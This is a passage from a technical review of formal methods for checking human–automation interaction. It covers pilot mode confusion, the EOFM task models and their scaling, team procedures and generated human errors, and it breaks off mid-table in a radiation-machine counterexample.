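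The last repair assumes that the pilot always knows when the button press has had no effect. The new rule blocks the press in the autopilot and in the mental model at the same time, even though the mental model was supposed to have no ALT CAP mode. A real pilot might press the button, assume that it worked and be surprised when the aircraft levels off. If an analyst tested this by blocking the press only in the autopilot, the disagreement would return.

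Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reverses the pilot's belief about capture at any moment, and the search then found many disagreements. Rushby added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and made the pilot look at it before every action. With these changes, pilot and autopilot agreed after each of the pilot's actions. But the model treats looking and acting as a single step, so the autopilot can't change mode between them. In the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain acted. With the original autopilot, a captain who had checked such a light half a second before acting would still have missed the change.

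Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot and presented it only as a demonstration of the method. Campos and Harrison (2001) pointed out that Leveson and Palmer's analysis and Rushby's were both retrospective, based on experience from flight simulations. Finding a known problem is weak evidence that the method would have found it in time. The problems in the repaired designs are better evidence, because Rushby found the first of them in a design that two experts had already examined.

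### When the machine refuses

Rushby notes that this method amounts to checking whether one system conforms to another. This is a basic function of tools for process algebras, which are mathematical languages that describe systems by the events they take part in. Some process algebras also record which events a system may refuse, and this matters for mode confusion.

Suppose a man believes that his phone will always let him make an emergency call, but the phone ignores every key while it installs an update. Everything the phone does is something he expects, so a comparison of the events that each model allows finds no problem. The phone merely does less than he expects. To find the confusion, the analyst has to compare pairs (t, X), where t is a sequence of events and X is a set of events that the system may refuse after t. Such a pair is called a failure. The phone holds no surprises for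 its owner if

failures(phone) ⊆ failures(mental model)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The pair consisting of "update starts" and {emergency call} belongs to the phone but not to the owner's mental model, so the check fails.

This gives a precise definition of mode confusion, which occurs when the machine does or refuses something that the operator's mental model does not allow. Using the definition also requires deciding which events are relevant to safety. If the phone refuses to change its ringtone during the update, the owner may be just as surprised, but nobody is in danger.

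### The least an operator has to know

In these comparisons, an analyst first has to guess what the operator believes. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann asked instead what the operator needs to know. Degani and Heymann (2000), in *Pilot-autopilot interaction*, describe the interaction in terms of the user's tasks, the user's model of the machine and the interface. The interface is adequate for a task if three conditions hold:

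- the user never believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another
- the user knows about every mode change that the machine can make and that matters to the task
- the user never expects a change that the machine cannot make.

An interface can fail these conditions even for a perfectly trained user. If two internal states look the same on the display but respond differently to the same button, the user cannot predict what the button will do. Rushby mentions that Degani and Heymann found this problem in an autopilot then in use.

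Degani and Heymann find the least a user must know by starting with the full machine and merging states that the user can treat alike. Their example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states: three low, two medium and three high. The transmission shifts automatically within each group, and the driver pushes a lever up or pulls it down to change groups.

The driver does not need to distinguish the three high states, because pulling the lever down from any of them leads to medium. The two medium states can be merged too. But pushing the lever up leads to medium from the first or second low state and directly to high from the third, so a driver who knows only that the transmission is in low cannot predict what pushing the lever up will do.

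Merging just the first two low states does not work either. They respond to the lever in the same way, but an automatic upshift leads from the first to the second and from the second to the third. After feeling one shift, a driver whose model merged them would not know whether the transmission had reached the third. So all three low states must stay separate, and the smallest adequate model has five states instead of eight.

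Given this result, the designer could add a display that shows which low state the transmission is in, so that the driver does not have to count shifts. Or the designer could make the lever always lead from low to medium. The low states could then be merged as well, leaving the driver with only low, medium and high to remember.

### Full control

Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur generalized and automated this idea. In the workshop proceedings edited by Bolton and colleagues, they distinguish commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which are events the machine causes and the operator notices. The machine may also take internal steps that the operator cannot see.

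A mental model gives full control if the operator always knows which commands are available and is never surprised by an observation. Let s be a state of the machine and m a state of the mental model that can result from the same history of commands and observations. For every such pair,

commands(s) = commands(m)

observations(s) ⊆ observations(m)

The conditions differ because the operator chooses the commands but not the observations. The driver can expect a shift that does not happen, but must know exactly what the lever can do.

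Combéfis and Pecheur offer two algorithms for finding the smallest such model. One merges machine states that the operator can handle in the same way. The other makes a series of guesses and checks each against a "teacher", a program that uses the machine model to determine whether a sequence of events must, may or cannot be part of the mental model. Both are part of a tool built on the model checker Java Pathfinder.

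Some machines have no full-control model, and for these the tool returns a sequence of events that causes the problem. For example, a pump might silently lock its keypad at some point after the last key press. The nurse cannot tell from the visible history whether the start key will work. A "locked" light would solve the problem by turning this internal step into an observation.

The size of the smallest model is also a rough measure of difficulty, because an operator is unlikely to remember hundreds of states. But it can overstate the difficulty, because full control requires the operator to know every command, and most nurses, for example, never need a pump's maintenance menu. Combéfis and Pecheur were therefore working on a version that covers only the commands needed for a given task.

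### Whose mental model?

The main objection to all this work is that real mental models are messier than state machines. The psychologist Donald Norman observed that they are incomplete and unstable. People forget parts of them, confuse similar devices and may use a different simplification from one day to the next. Researchers also have no direct way to find out what a pilot's mental model is.

Rushby accepts that analysts cannot know what a particular pilot believes, but argues that they do not need to, because the purpose is to find designs likely to cause errors. If a reasonable mental model leads to a surprise, the design deserves attention whether or not anyone holds that exact model. Human factors experts can suggest reasonable models, or analysts can derive them from training material.

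This reply is good when the search finds a disagreement but much weaker when it finds none, because a pilot with a different model may still be surprised. Training material may also be a poor guide to what pilots believe. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes research on the MD-11 that found the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of the rules. Pilots have to work out the rest from experience and may reach different conclusions.

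Rodriguez and colleagues avoid part of the objection by modelling the behaviour that the pilot has been led to expect and depends on, rather than the pilot's mind. Combéfis and Pecheur likewise describe the model that the designer intends people to use when operating the machine, and their result applies to a perfect user who follows it exactly. A design that would surprise even this user is at fault, but ordinary users may still have trouble with one that would not.

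Denis Javaux gave more weight to psychology and tried to predict how mental models go wrong. According to Rushby, Javaux and Peter Polson proposed that people unconsciously simplify what they know by dropping the parts they rarely use. Suppose an autopilot enters a mode only if conditions A and B are both true, and B is true on 99 flights out of 100. On those 99 flights, A seems to be enough. A pilot who learned the full rule in training may eventually remember only A and be surprised when B is false and the autopilot does not enter the mode.

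The same process could produce the mental model in the MD-88 case. Pilots change the climb rate at many points in a climb, and capture stays armed except when they do so during the short period of levelling off. Pilots therefore come to believe from experience that an armed capture stays armed, and years of uneventful flying may strengthen this false belief.

Rushby suggests combining the two methods. An analyst could take the model in the training material, remove the rarely used parts as Javaux and Polson describe, and check the result against the real system. This would replace a guess about the pilot's beliefs with a prediction that psychologists can test. Rushby acknowledges that the combined method would still not cover a pilot who knows the right rule but fails to recall it or is too busy to apply it.

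### Speed protection and a climb during descent

Some surprises depend on speed and altitude, which Rushby's MD-88 model left out. An earlier version of the speed protection on Airbus aircraft such as the A320 could change the autopilot's mode if the aircraft flew too fast during a descent. If the selected altitude was above the aircraft, the autopilot switched to a climb mode. Pilots often select a higher altitude during an approach, in case they have to abandon the landing. The autopilot could therefore start to climb while they were descending towards the runway.

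To find this problem, the analyst has to model how the aircraft moves as well as which modes it has. Speed and altitude vary continuously, and model checkers can handle only a few continuous quantities at a time. In the proceedings edited by Bolton and colleagues, Ellen Bass, John Rushby and others get around this limit by replacing the equations of motion with loose relations that allow everything the real aircraft can do and some things it cannot. A simple one might be that the altitude does not rise while the aircraft is pitched down.

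They then search for states in which the pilot's mental mode and the aircraft's behavior disagree, such as when the mental mode is "descend" but the aircraft is climbing. A loose model may reach such a state by an unrealistic path, such as one on which the aircraft gains 100 knots in a second. The analyst adds a limit on acceleration and searches again. If the disagreement disappears, it was a false alarm. Otherwise, the analyst keeps refining the model until the path is realistic, then tries to reproduce it in a detailed simulation.

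Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, applied this combination to a 1994 incident involving the old speed protection. Tarom flight 381, an Airbus A310, unexpectedly climbed during its approach to Paris and stalled before the crew recovered control. Gelman and colleagues found that model checking alone had difficulty with such a system and that simulation could make up for some of its weaknesses. A simulation calculates the aircraft's motion in detail, and analysts can use the model checker to help choose which simulations to run. As in the MD-88 study, the analysts already knew what had gone wrong.

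### Knowledge, belief and Air France 447

In a comparison of two state machines, the pilot always believes something definite: the climb has a limit or it does not. A real pilot may be unsure, or may wrongly assume that the other pilot has noticed a problem. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, can describe such situations. It adds to ordinary logic the symbol K, so that

K_pilot(stalled)

means that the pilot knows the aircraft has stalled. Formally, the statement is true if the aircraft has stalled in every situation that the pilot cannot rule out. A similar symbol, B, stands for belief. Anything a person knows must be true, but a belief can be false. The symbols can also be combined, so B_copilot(K_captain(stalled)) means that the copilot believes the captain knows about the stall.

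Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew mostly kept the nose up.

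Comparing a pilot's mental model with the machine reveals one source of confusion. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft was no longer stalled, but it also stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot might reasonably believe that the warning sounds exactly when the aircraft is stalled, and to that pilot, lowering the nose would appear to cause the stall, even though it was the correct action.

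Epistemic logic can be used to work backwards from the pilot's action to what the pilot did not realise. Assume that

1. the pilot pulls up only if the pilot believes this is safe: pull ⇒ B(safe)
2. the pilot believes that pulling up in a stall is unsafe: B(stalled ⇒ ¬safe)
3. the pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite.

The pilot pulled up, so by the first assumption B(safe) is true. If the pilot had also believed that the aircraft was stalled, the second assumption would give B(¬safe), which contradicts B(safe). So the pilot did not believe the aircraft was stalled. An investigator can then ask why the cockpit did not convey the stall, and a designer can check whether a different display would have conveyed it.

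The argument uses a rule that standard logics of knowledge and belief take for granted:

B(p ⇒ q) ⇒ (B(p) ⇒ B(q))

In words, anyone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q. If people always followed this rule, they would believe every consequence of their beliefs, however long the chain of reasoning. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. A pilot who knew the complete rules of an autopilot would then foresee everything it could do, and much of the mode confusion that pilots experience would be impossible.

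The rule is particularly doubtful in an emergency. A frightened pilot surrounded by alarms may believe that the aircraft is stalled and know from training that pulling up is wrong, yet not connect the two. The pilot may also pull up from habit, which would violate the first assumption. The logic assumes that neither happens, so the analysis cannot provide evidence against either explanation. The difference matters for prevention because a clearer stall display helps a pilot who does not know about the stall, but a pilot who knows and cannot think it through may need more practice in recovering from one.

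Logics that limit how far people reason from their beliefs are more realistic, but the analyst then has to decide which conclusions a pilot under stress would reach. Checking claims about knowledge also takes a lot of computation, as Wang and Pinto discuss in their survey. The checker has to track every set of situations that the pilot might be unable to tell apart. Rushby's final autopilot has only seven states but 127 such sets, and each additional state roughly doubles the number.

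## 1997 to 2016: task models that a model checker can read

Analysts can find out what a nurse is supposed to do with a pump even when they can't find out what the nurse believes about it. The steps are in the manual and the hospital's procedures, and an observer can watch people carry them out. Human factors engineers collect this information through task analysis, which breaks a job into goals, the activities that achieve them, and single actions such as pressing a key. They use the resulting task model to design procedures, displays, controls and training.

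Task models suit model checking because they are discrete. A key press has either happened or not, so a program can enumerate the possibilities. It cannot do this for ACT-R, in which memories fade continuously. Task models may also save the analyst work, because human factors engineers often write them anyway. By combining a task model with a model of the machine, an analyst can search for a sequence of events that leads to an accident even though the operator does everything right.

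### Early notations and translations

Mitchell and Miller published the Operator Function Model in 1986 to help design information displays. It describes an operator's job as a hierarchy of activities, with conditions on when each one applies. In 1997 Fabio Paternò and colleagues introduced ConcurTaskTrees, which represents a task as a tree and shows how its parts relate in time.

A model checker cannot read such diagrams directly, so researchers translated them into languages that had suitable tools. Bolton and colleagues review several of these translations. Philippe Palanque and colleagues translated tasks from User Action Notation, which describes work at a desktop computer, into a kind of Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. They then checked how a customer uses a cash machine. Paternò and colleagues translated ConcurTaskTrees into LOTOS, a language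 for processes that run side by side. They could then check how several people manage runway traffic, together with their displays, the automation and the surroundings. Yamine Aït-Ameur and colleagues translated ConcurTaskTrees into Event-B, which relies on theorem proving, and verified how a person uses a dialog box for converting currencies.

Other researchers wrote the task directly in the checker's language. Elsa Gunter and colleagues did this for a portable device that identifies hospital patients and equipment. They showed that a "protection envelope" in the device's software would prevent staff who followed the modelled tasks from entering corrupted data.

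Both approaches had drawbacks. ConcurTaskTrees could not express every relation that analysts needed, such as some combinations of how many steps a person must do and whether the steps may overlap. User Action Notation could, but it assumed that the operator used a mouse and keyboard, so it did not suit cars or cockpits. Writing the task directly in a model checker's language avoided these limits, but analysts had to do it by hand in a notation designed for other purposes. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presented the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a language meant to solve both problems, with a program that translates it automatically for a model checker.

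### A task in EOFM

An EOFM task consists of activities, which can contain smaller activities, and actions, which cannot be divided further. Most actions are observable, such as pressing a key. An action can also be internal, such as remembering a number, which the model represents as a stored value.

Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, describes how a nurse enters a value into a simplified version of the Baxter pain pump. For a dose, the task looks like this:

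- Set the dose (do both parts in order)
  - Change the displayed value (do one or more parts, one at a time)
    - Change a digit: press "up"
    - Move to another digit: press "left" or "right"
    - Clear the value: press "clear"
  - Accept the value: press "enter"

An activity can have a precondition, which must be true before it starts, a repeat condition, which must be true for the nurse to do it again, and a completion condition, which is true when it has finished. The precondition of "Set the dose" is that the pump is prompting for a dose, and the activity is complete when the pump is no longer prompting for one. "Change the displayed value" starts and repeats if the displayed value differs from the prescribed one, and is complete when the two values match.

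### Ready, executing and done

To turn this outline into something a computer can run, EOFM gives each activity and action one of three execution states: ready (waiting to start), executing, or done. Two formulas derive from the outline when a part may start and when an activity may end:

start = (parent = executing) ∧ S

end = D ∧ (no part = executing)

A part's parent is the activity that contains it. S is a condition on the other parts of the same parent, and D is a condition on the activity's own parts. Both depend on the decomposition operator, a label the analyst attaches to each activity to show how many of its parts the human operator does and in what order.

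| Decomposition operator | Permitted orders for two parts, A and B | S: before a part starts | D: before the activity ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ord | A then B | previous part done | last part done |
| xor | A alone, or B alone | all other parts ready | at least one part done |
| and_seq | A then B, or B then A | no other part executing | every part done |
| or_seq | as and_seq, or just one of them | no other part executing | at least one part done |
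| optor_seq | as or_seq, or neither | no other part executing | no requirement |
| and_par, or_par, optor_par | as the three above, but A and B may overlap | no requirement | as the three above |
| sync | A and B at the same moment | all start together | every part done |

The first part of an "ord" activity has no previous part, so it can start as soon as its parent is executing. An action has no parts, so its end condition is always true.

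These formulas combine with the analyst's three conditions to give the rules for an activity:

- ready to executing: start ∧ precondition ∧ ¬completion
- ready to done: start ∧ completion
- executing to executing again: end ∧ repeat ∧ ¬completion
- executing to done: end ∧ completion
- done to ready: reset

The second rule lets the operator skip an activity whose purpose is already achieved. If the pump already displays the prescribed dose, the nurse goes straight to "enter". The reset condition is true for a part when its parent repeats or returns to ready. A whole task resets as soon as it is done, so the nurse can program the pump again later.

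### One activity as guarded transitions

The translator writes these rules in the language of SAL (Symbolic Analysis Laboratory), a set of tools that includes a symbolic model checker. A SAL model consists of guarded transitions. Each has a guard, which is a condition that must be true, and a list of variables to change when the transition happens. In slightly simplified notation, "change the displayed value" becomes four transitions:

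1. change = ready ∧ set = executing ∧ value ≠ prescribed → change′ = executing
2. change = ready ∧ set = executing ∧ value = prescribed → change′ = done
3. change = executing ∧ E ∧ value ≠ prescribed → change′ = executing, and all its parts′ = ready
4. change = executing ∧ E ∧ value = prescribed → change′ = done

The guard is on the left of each arrow, and a prime marks a variable's next value. E is the activity's end condition. For "or_seq", E is true when at least one part is done and none is executing.

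Suppose the prescribed dose is 0.2 ml and the display shows 0.0, with the cursor on the last digit. The first transition starts the activity. The nurse presses "up", the display shows 0.1, and the third transition can reset the parts so that the nurse can press "up" again. When the display shows 0.2, the fourth transition can end the activity, and the nurse can press "enter". When several guards are true at once, the checker explores every choice, including those where the nurse clears the value first or moves the cursor back and forth.

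Two more variables synchronize the nurse and the pump. One shows that the interface is ready for input, and the other shows that the nurse has acted. The modelled nurse presses a key only when the interface is ready, then waits for the pump to register it. This prevents keystrokes from getting lost between the two models, but the modelled nurse never presses a key before the pump is ready, although real people sometimes do.

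### The driver who ran a red light

Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass demonstrated the method on a car with a simple cruise control. The car approaches a traffic light through seven positions, from "very, very far" to "at intersection". It can be stopped or moving at a slow, moderate or fast speed. Halfway along, another car may merge from a ramp. The light cycles through four steps of green, one of yellow and three of red.

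At each position the driver can do one or more things at once, and then the car, the light and the traffic move on by one step. The driver's three tasks are to drive at the desired speed, avoid merging traffic, and respond to the light. To stop at the light, the driver can either brake when very close to it or take the foot off the accelerator earlier and roll to a stop. After starting to roll, the driver brakes only if the car has not slowed down.

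If the driver releases the accelerator while cruise control is on, the car slows to the cruise speed and stays there. Braking switches cruise control off. The car has no cruise control light, so the driver can tell that cruise control is on only if the car keeps its speed with no foot on the accelerator.

Bolton and colleagues checked that the car never reaches the intersection while moving on a red light:

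G ¬(position = at intersection ∧ speed ≠ stopped ∧ light = red)

The checker found this counterexample:

| Position | Light | Speed | What the driver does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very, very far | green | slow | presses the accelerator to reach the desired speed, moderate |
| Very far | green | moderate | switches on cruise control and releases the accelerator |
| Far | green | moderate | makes no change |
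| Merging | green | moderate | presses the accelerator to let the other car in behind |
| Close | yellow | fast | releases the accelerator to roll to a stop |
| Very close | red | moderate | has felt the car slow down, so makes no change |
| At intersection | red | moderate | |

(The published path gives the speed at "very close" as slow, but under the model's own rules the car stops slowing at its cruise speed, which is moderate.)

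Every action in the table follows the driver's task. The driver takes the slowing as a sign that the car is rolling to a stop, when it is only returning to its cruise speed. This mistake is possible because the driver has to speed up for the other car. If the driver had not sped up, releasing the accelerator would not have slowed the car, and the driver would have braked.

The example depends on the model being coarse. A real driver might notice that the car had stopped slowing and brake in time, but in the model the car is already at the intersection by the time its speed levels off. The counterexample therefore shows that the car can mislead a driver, but not how often a driver would fail to recover.

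Bolton and colleagues then added an indicator light for the cruise control. They changed the driver's task so that the driver checks the indicator and, if cruise control is on, switches it off while releasing the accelerator. With these changes, the property held. But the proof assumes that the driver looks at the indicator every time, just as Rushby's repaired autopilot needed a pilot who looked at a light before every action.

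### Why checking the interface would not find it

The cruise control in this example works as designed, so a check of its functions would find nothing wrong. It holds the set speed, lets the driver accelerate past that speed, and switches off when the driver brakes.

A check for visible feedback, like the one on the Alaris pump, could find that no display shows whether cruise control is on. The model would contain no traffic light, merging car or driver, so the analyst would have to judge whether the missing display matters. Bolton and colleagues note in their review that checks of the interface alone can find only conditions that people suspect may lead to accidents. Adding the task and the road to the model shows how the missing display can lead to an accident.

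Modeling a driver who may press anything would not help either, because that driver could keep a foot on the accelerator through the red light, and the property would fail with or without the indicator. The task model excludes that driver, so the check can show the difference between the two designs.

### How large the models can get

The decomposition operators greatly affect the number of states. In the 2011 tests, Bolton and colleagues modelled a person doing a single activity made up of key presses. Bolton's thesis gives the figures for 24 keys. When the person had to press the keys in order, the model had 102 states and the check took 2.6 seconds. When the person had to press all of them but could do so in any order and with overlaps, the model had about 565 billion states and the check took 21 seconds.

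The published state counts exactly fit 4n + 6 for n keys pressed in order and 2 · 3ⁿ + 4 for n keys whose presses may overlap. The 3ⁿ arises because each key press can be ready, executing or done, independently of the others. Requiring at least one of the 24 overlapping key presses, rather than all of them, hardly changed the number of states but increased the checking time from 21 seconds to 146.

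A task model can also reduce the number of states in the whole system, because a nurse who follows a procedure does not try every sequence of keys. Bolton tested this on a much simplified model of a pain pump. The checker had run out of memory on a less simplified version, even though that version left out the security code and the steps for clearing air from the tube. The simplified model had 78.8 billion states when the nurse could press any key and 1.5 billion when the nurse followed the task, a reduction of 98 per cent. But the check took 10.6 hours with the task model instead of 129 seconds without it, because the task model added 48 variables and longer paths to search.

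Many of those extra steps affected nothing outside the task model. To press "up" once, the nurse's model had to start "set the dose", then "change the displayed value", then "change a digit", and later end them one by one. The pump responds only to the key press. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses*, therefore wrote a new translator that works out the state of most activities from the states of their actions. For example, an activity without a repeat or completion condition is

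- ready if all its parts are ready
- done if all its parts are done
- executing otherwise.

An activity with a completion condition still needs a variable of its own, because all its parts may be done before that condition is met. An activity that can repeat needs another variable to show that it is still under way after its parts have returned to the ready state.

The table compares the two translators on the same models. Each test task contains two activities with one action each. The person may do one, both or neither, and the activities may overlap.

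| Model | States, old | Seconds, old | States, new | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test task | 92 | 0.06 | 18 | 0.04 |
| 5 test tasks | 3.8 million | 10.3 | 1,184 | 0.30 |
| 10 test tasks | 740 billion | 42,889 | 73,728 | 1.6 |
| Cruise control | 11,964 | 0.77 | 5,162 | 0.33 |
| Radiation therapy machine | 31,968 | 0.44 | 7,200 | 0.23 |
| Pain pump | 4,072,083 | 90.4 | 15,388 | 5.6 |

The time for the largest test fell from almost 12 hours to under two seconds. Most of the realistic models improved by a factor of about two, because much of their size comes from the machine and its surroundings. The pain pump model, which has the most complicated tasks, improved much more. The number of states still grows exponentially with the new translator, but more slowly. Going from nine test tasks to ten multiplied the states by 11 with the old translator and by 2.2 with the new one.

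To test whether the faster translation described the same behaviour as the slower one, Bolton and colleagues took tasks with three actions and listed the 26 ways in which a person could perform none, some or all of them. They then used the model checker to find which of these ways each translation allowed. The translations allowed the same ways for every decomposition operator they tested.

### Teams of operators

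Two pilots and a controller can each do their jobs correctly and still set the wrong course if the procedure that connects their work has a gap. Paternò and colleagues identified three ways to model a team: one large task model for everybody, separate models with links between them, or separate models plus a shared structure that coordinates them. Bass, Bolton and others added a fourth, in which people have both individual and shared tasks.

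They built this fourth approach into an extension called EOFM with communications. Each shared activity lists the people who take part. A tenth decomposition operator, "com", represents one person telling others something. It copies a value from the speaker to the listeners.

*Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)* (Bolton and Bass, 2017) uses EOFM to check the procedure by which a controller gives an airliner a new heading. The flying pilot dials the heading into a window on the autopilot panel. The other pilot points at the window and reads back to the controller the heading he or she heard. If the two headings differ, the pilots correct the mismatch. If the controller hears the wrong heading, the procedure starts again. The flying pilot makes the autopilot follow the new heading only after these checks.

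The property is

G (heading change = done ⇒ heading in window = heading the controller intended)

The checker proved the property in 3.6 seconds, after visiting 6,498 states. A procedure that never finished would also satisfy this property, so Bolton and Bass checked separately that the heading change always ends. In this version everyone hears correctly, so the proof covers only the logic of the procedure. They also checked the procedure with misheard headings, a form of generated error. It still worked with any single mishearing but failed with some pairs.

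### Checklists, manuals and the space station

A written procedure is already close to a task model, and turning it into one can expose faults before any check begins. Bolton and Bass give the example of the patient's manual for a ventricular assist device, a pump that helps a weak heart. To model the manual's alarm-response instructions in EOFM, the analysts had to specify every step, and they found that the manual left out which end of a battery cable to disconnect. It also put steps that did not fix the problem ahead of ones that did. After the analysts changed one decomposition operator so that the patient could do the steps in any order, the checker confirmed that a better order was possible.

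Order also mattered in an aircraft's landing checklist. Pilots arm the spoilers, which are plates on the wings that reduce lift, so that they deploy automatically at touchdown. If a pilot arms them before the landing gear doors have fully opened, they may deploy in the air and cause a hard landing. Pilots generally follow the order of the checklist but can complete items out of sequence, so Bolton and Bass wrote one task model that kept the order and one that allowed any order. In the second model, the checker found that a pilot could arm the spoilers too early.

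The European Space Agency funded VASCO, a study of written procedures. Its researchers developed their own method instead of using EOFM. One of them, Denis Javaux, had studied how pilots forget rarely used autopilot rules. The method starts from 38 questions about how people and automation work together, such as whether the system informs the operator when its state changes. Analysts choose the relevant questions, model each part of the system, run the checks, and use the results to suggest improvements.

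The case study was the life-support system of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. In *A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations*, Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues (2014) explain that Columbus had been in use for several years and had a database of problems, including procedures that sometimes failed. They suspected that operators were using some procedures when the automation was in the wrong mode.

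Although the procedures were in a computer-readable format, a person had to complete the translation into a model, because the procedures contained notes and instructions in ordinary language and it was sometimes unclear which part of a display a step referred to.

Wortelen, Sievi and Javaux (2014), in *Verification Models for Advanced Human-Automation Interaction in Safety Critical Flight Operations*, report that the result of one procedure depended on the system's state when the operator began, but nothing at the start of the procedure specified the right state. They proposed adding that information and changing procedure writers' checklists to prevent the same gap in future procedures.

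They found two further weaknesses by adding mistakes to the operator's behaviour. Some controls on a display were easy to confuse, and the operator could confuse them again in the steps meant to catch the mistake. They suggested splitting the display in two. They also compared procedures that check each command immediately with one that checks them all at the end. An operator who left out a command was less likely to notice with the immediate checks, perhaps because someone who skips a command tends to skip the next line too.

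Wortelen and colleagues concluded that much of the checking could be automated, but that experts in human factors, operations and the system were still needed to choose the questions and interpret the results. Some questions also needed simulation or expert review. They recommended that space projects build the necessary models during design, because creating them afterwards takes a lot of work.

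### What the analyst has to assume

The analyst decides what counts as the correct task, and a small change to that task can hide a problem. In the cruise control example, the driver does not remember switching it on. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have given the driver this memory, but the model checker would then have missed the danger. An analyst may need to check both a driver who remembers and one who forgets.

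EOFM also makes the operator unrealistically attentive. The modelled driver always has the latest information about the light, the traffic and the speed, while a real driver has to look at each of them. The modelled driver also cannot stop responding to the light when another car cuts in, although User Action Notation and ConcurTaskTrees can represent such interruptions. Finally, the analyst has to reduce speeds and distances to a few discrete levels.

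The University at Buffalo's *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) and EOFM with Communications (EOFMC)* page offers the translators as free downloads, along with a tool that draws each step of a counterexample on the task diagram. But Bolton and Bass wrote in 2017 that they and their collaborators had done most of the EOFM studies. So there is little evidence of how well the method works for engineers who did not help develop it.

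The most serious limitation is that people do not always follow the procedure. A proof that the correct procedure is safe does not apply once someone leaves out a step, and experienced crews do leave out steps. Bolton and Bass cite the crash of a Gulfstream jet on 31 May 2014, which killed all seven people on board. The crew's failure to follow procedures contributed to the crash.

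## 2001 to 2019: adding human error to task models

To cover operators who depart from the procedure, an analyst can start from the correct task and let the modelled operator depart from it a limited number of times. The earlier model, in which the operator may press anything, also covers these departures, but many systems fail that check whatever their design. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) point out in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* that a pilot can always crash an aircraft. To model a limited number of departures, the analyst needs a description of the ways in which people depart from a task.

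### Visible errors and their mental causes

In 1993 Erik Hollnagel classified errors by what an observer can see and called the classes phenotypes, the biologist's word for visible traits. The simplest phenotypes each concern one action in a plan. Four of them are about timing, because a person may start or finish an action too early or too late. The other five are about which action the person performs:

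- omission: leaving out an action
- jump forward: performing an action that belongs later in the plan
- jump backward: performing an earlier action again
- repetition: repeating the last action
- intrusion: performing an action that is not in the plan.

More complicated errors combine these. For example, a person who swaps two neighbouring steps skips the first, does the second, and then jumps back to the first.

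In 1990, James Reason classified errors by their mental causes, which later researchers call genotypes. In a slip, a person knows the right procedure and means to follow it, but their attention fails. In a rule-based mistake, they apply a bad rule, or a good rule in the wrong situation. In a knowledge-based mistake, they don't know enough to work out what to do.

Suppose a nurse leaves the pump's minimum delay between doses at the wrong value. An observer sees an omission. If the nurse was interrupted, the error is a slip. If the nurse followed the procedure for another pump that has no such setting, it is a rule-based mistake. If the nurse does not know what the setting is for, it is a knowledge-based mistake. A reminder on the screen might be enough for the interrupted nurse, but the nurse who doesn't understand the setting probably needs training.

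Researchers have therefore mostly used phenotypes to detect errors or add them to models, and Reason's causes to design systems that make errors less likely, according to *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017). Neither classification specifies where in a task an error begins. Task models can show where, but they describe someone who knows the procedure, so methods based on them suit slips better than mistakes.

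### Errors inserted by hand

In a 2001 doctoral thesis at the University of York, Fields introduced patterns that an analyst could apply to a correct task model to add any of Hollnagel's phenotypes. The analyst chose a step and a pattern, and a model checker then searched for the consequences. Bastide and Basnyat later defined a language for such patterns and gave two examples. One makes a person repeat something, and the other makes a customer leave a card in the cash machine, which is a post-completion error. Paternò and Santoro used keywords to prompt analysts to consider how each part of a ConcurTaskTrees model could go wrong, including whole activities happening at the wrong time or not at all.

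All these methods depend on the analyst to guess which errors matter. If an analyst models a skipped step when the nurse sets the dose but not when the nurse sets the delay, the check will miss an accident that begins with a step skipped while setting the delay. Curzon and Blandford's cognitive rules can produce errors that nobody anticipated, but only errors that follow from the mental mechanisms in the rules.

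### Generating errors for every action

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu automated the insertion. Their program takes a correct task written in EOFM and replaces every action with a small structure that gives the modelled person these options:

- perform the correct action
- do nothing
- perform the correct action and then repeat it
- perform any other available action before, after or instead of the correct one.

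A counter records the number of errors, and the person can make another only while the count is below a maximum that the analyst sets. Without this cap, the person could do anything at any time, and the task model would no longer restrict the search. The method leaves out the four timing phenotypes because EOFM does not represent time explicitly.

The analyst no longer has to choose where errors occur. Bolton and colleagues recommend starting with a limit of one error and raising it until the analyst has learned enough or the computer can no longer complete the check.

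### The radiation machine

Bolton and colleagues tested their method on a much simpler machine loosely based on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s.

The modelled machine has an electron beam mode for shallow tissue and an x-ray mode for deeper tissue. The x-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times as large, so the machine moves a spreader into the beam to weaken it and make it even. An x-ray treatment without the spreader can kill the patient.

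The operator uses five keys: X and E to select a mode, Enter to confirm, Up to go back and B to fire. When the operator changes the mode, the spreader moves at once, but the power level changes only after a delay. The safety property is

G ¬(beam = fired ∧ power = x-ray ∧ spreader = out)

The property held when the operator made no errors. The checker visited 1,648 states in 0.9 seconds. With a cap of one error, it took 44 seconds to find this path for a patient who needs the electron beam:

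| Operator | Screen | Power | Spreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not started | choose a mode | not set | out |
| Presses X by mistake | confirm x-ray | x-ray | in |
| Notices and presses Up | choose a mode | x-ray | in |
| Presses E | confirm electron beam | x-ray, due to change | out |
| Presses Enter | electron beam, not ready | x-ray, due to change | out |
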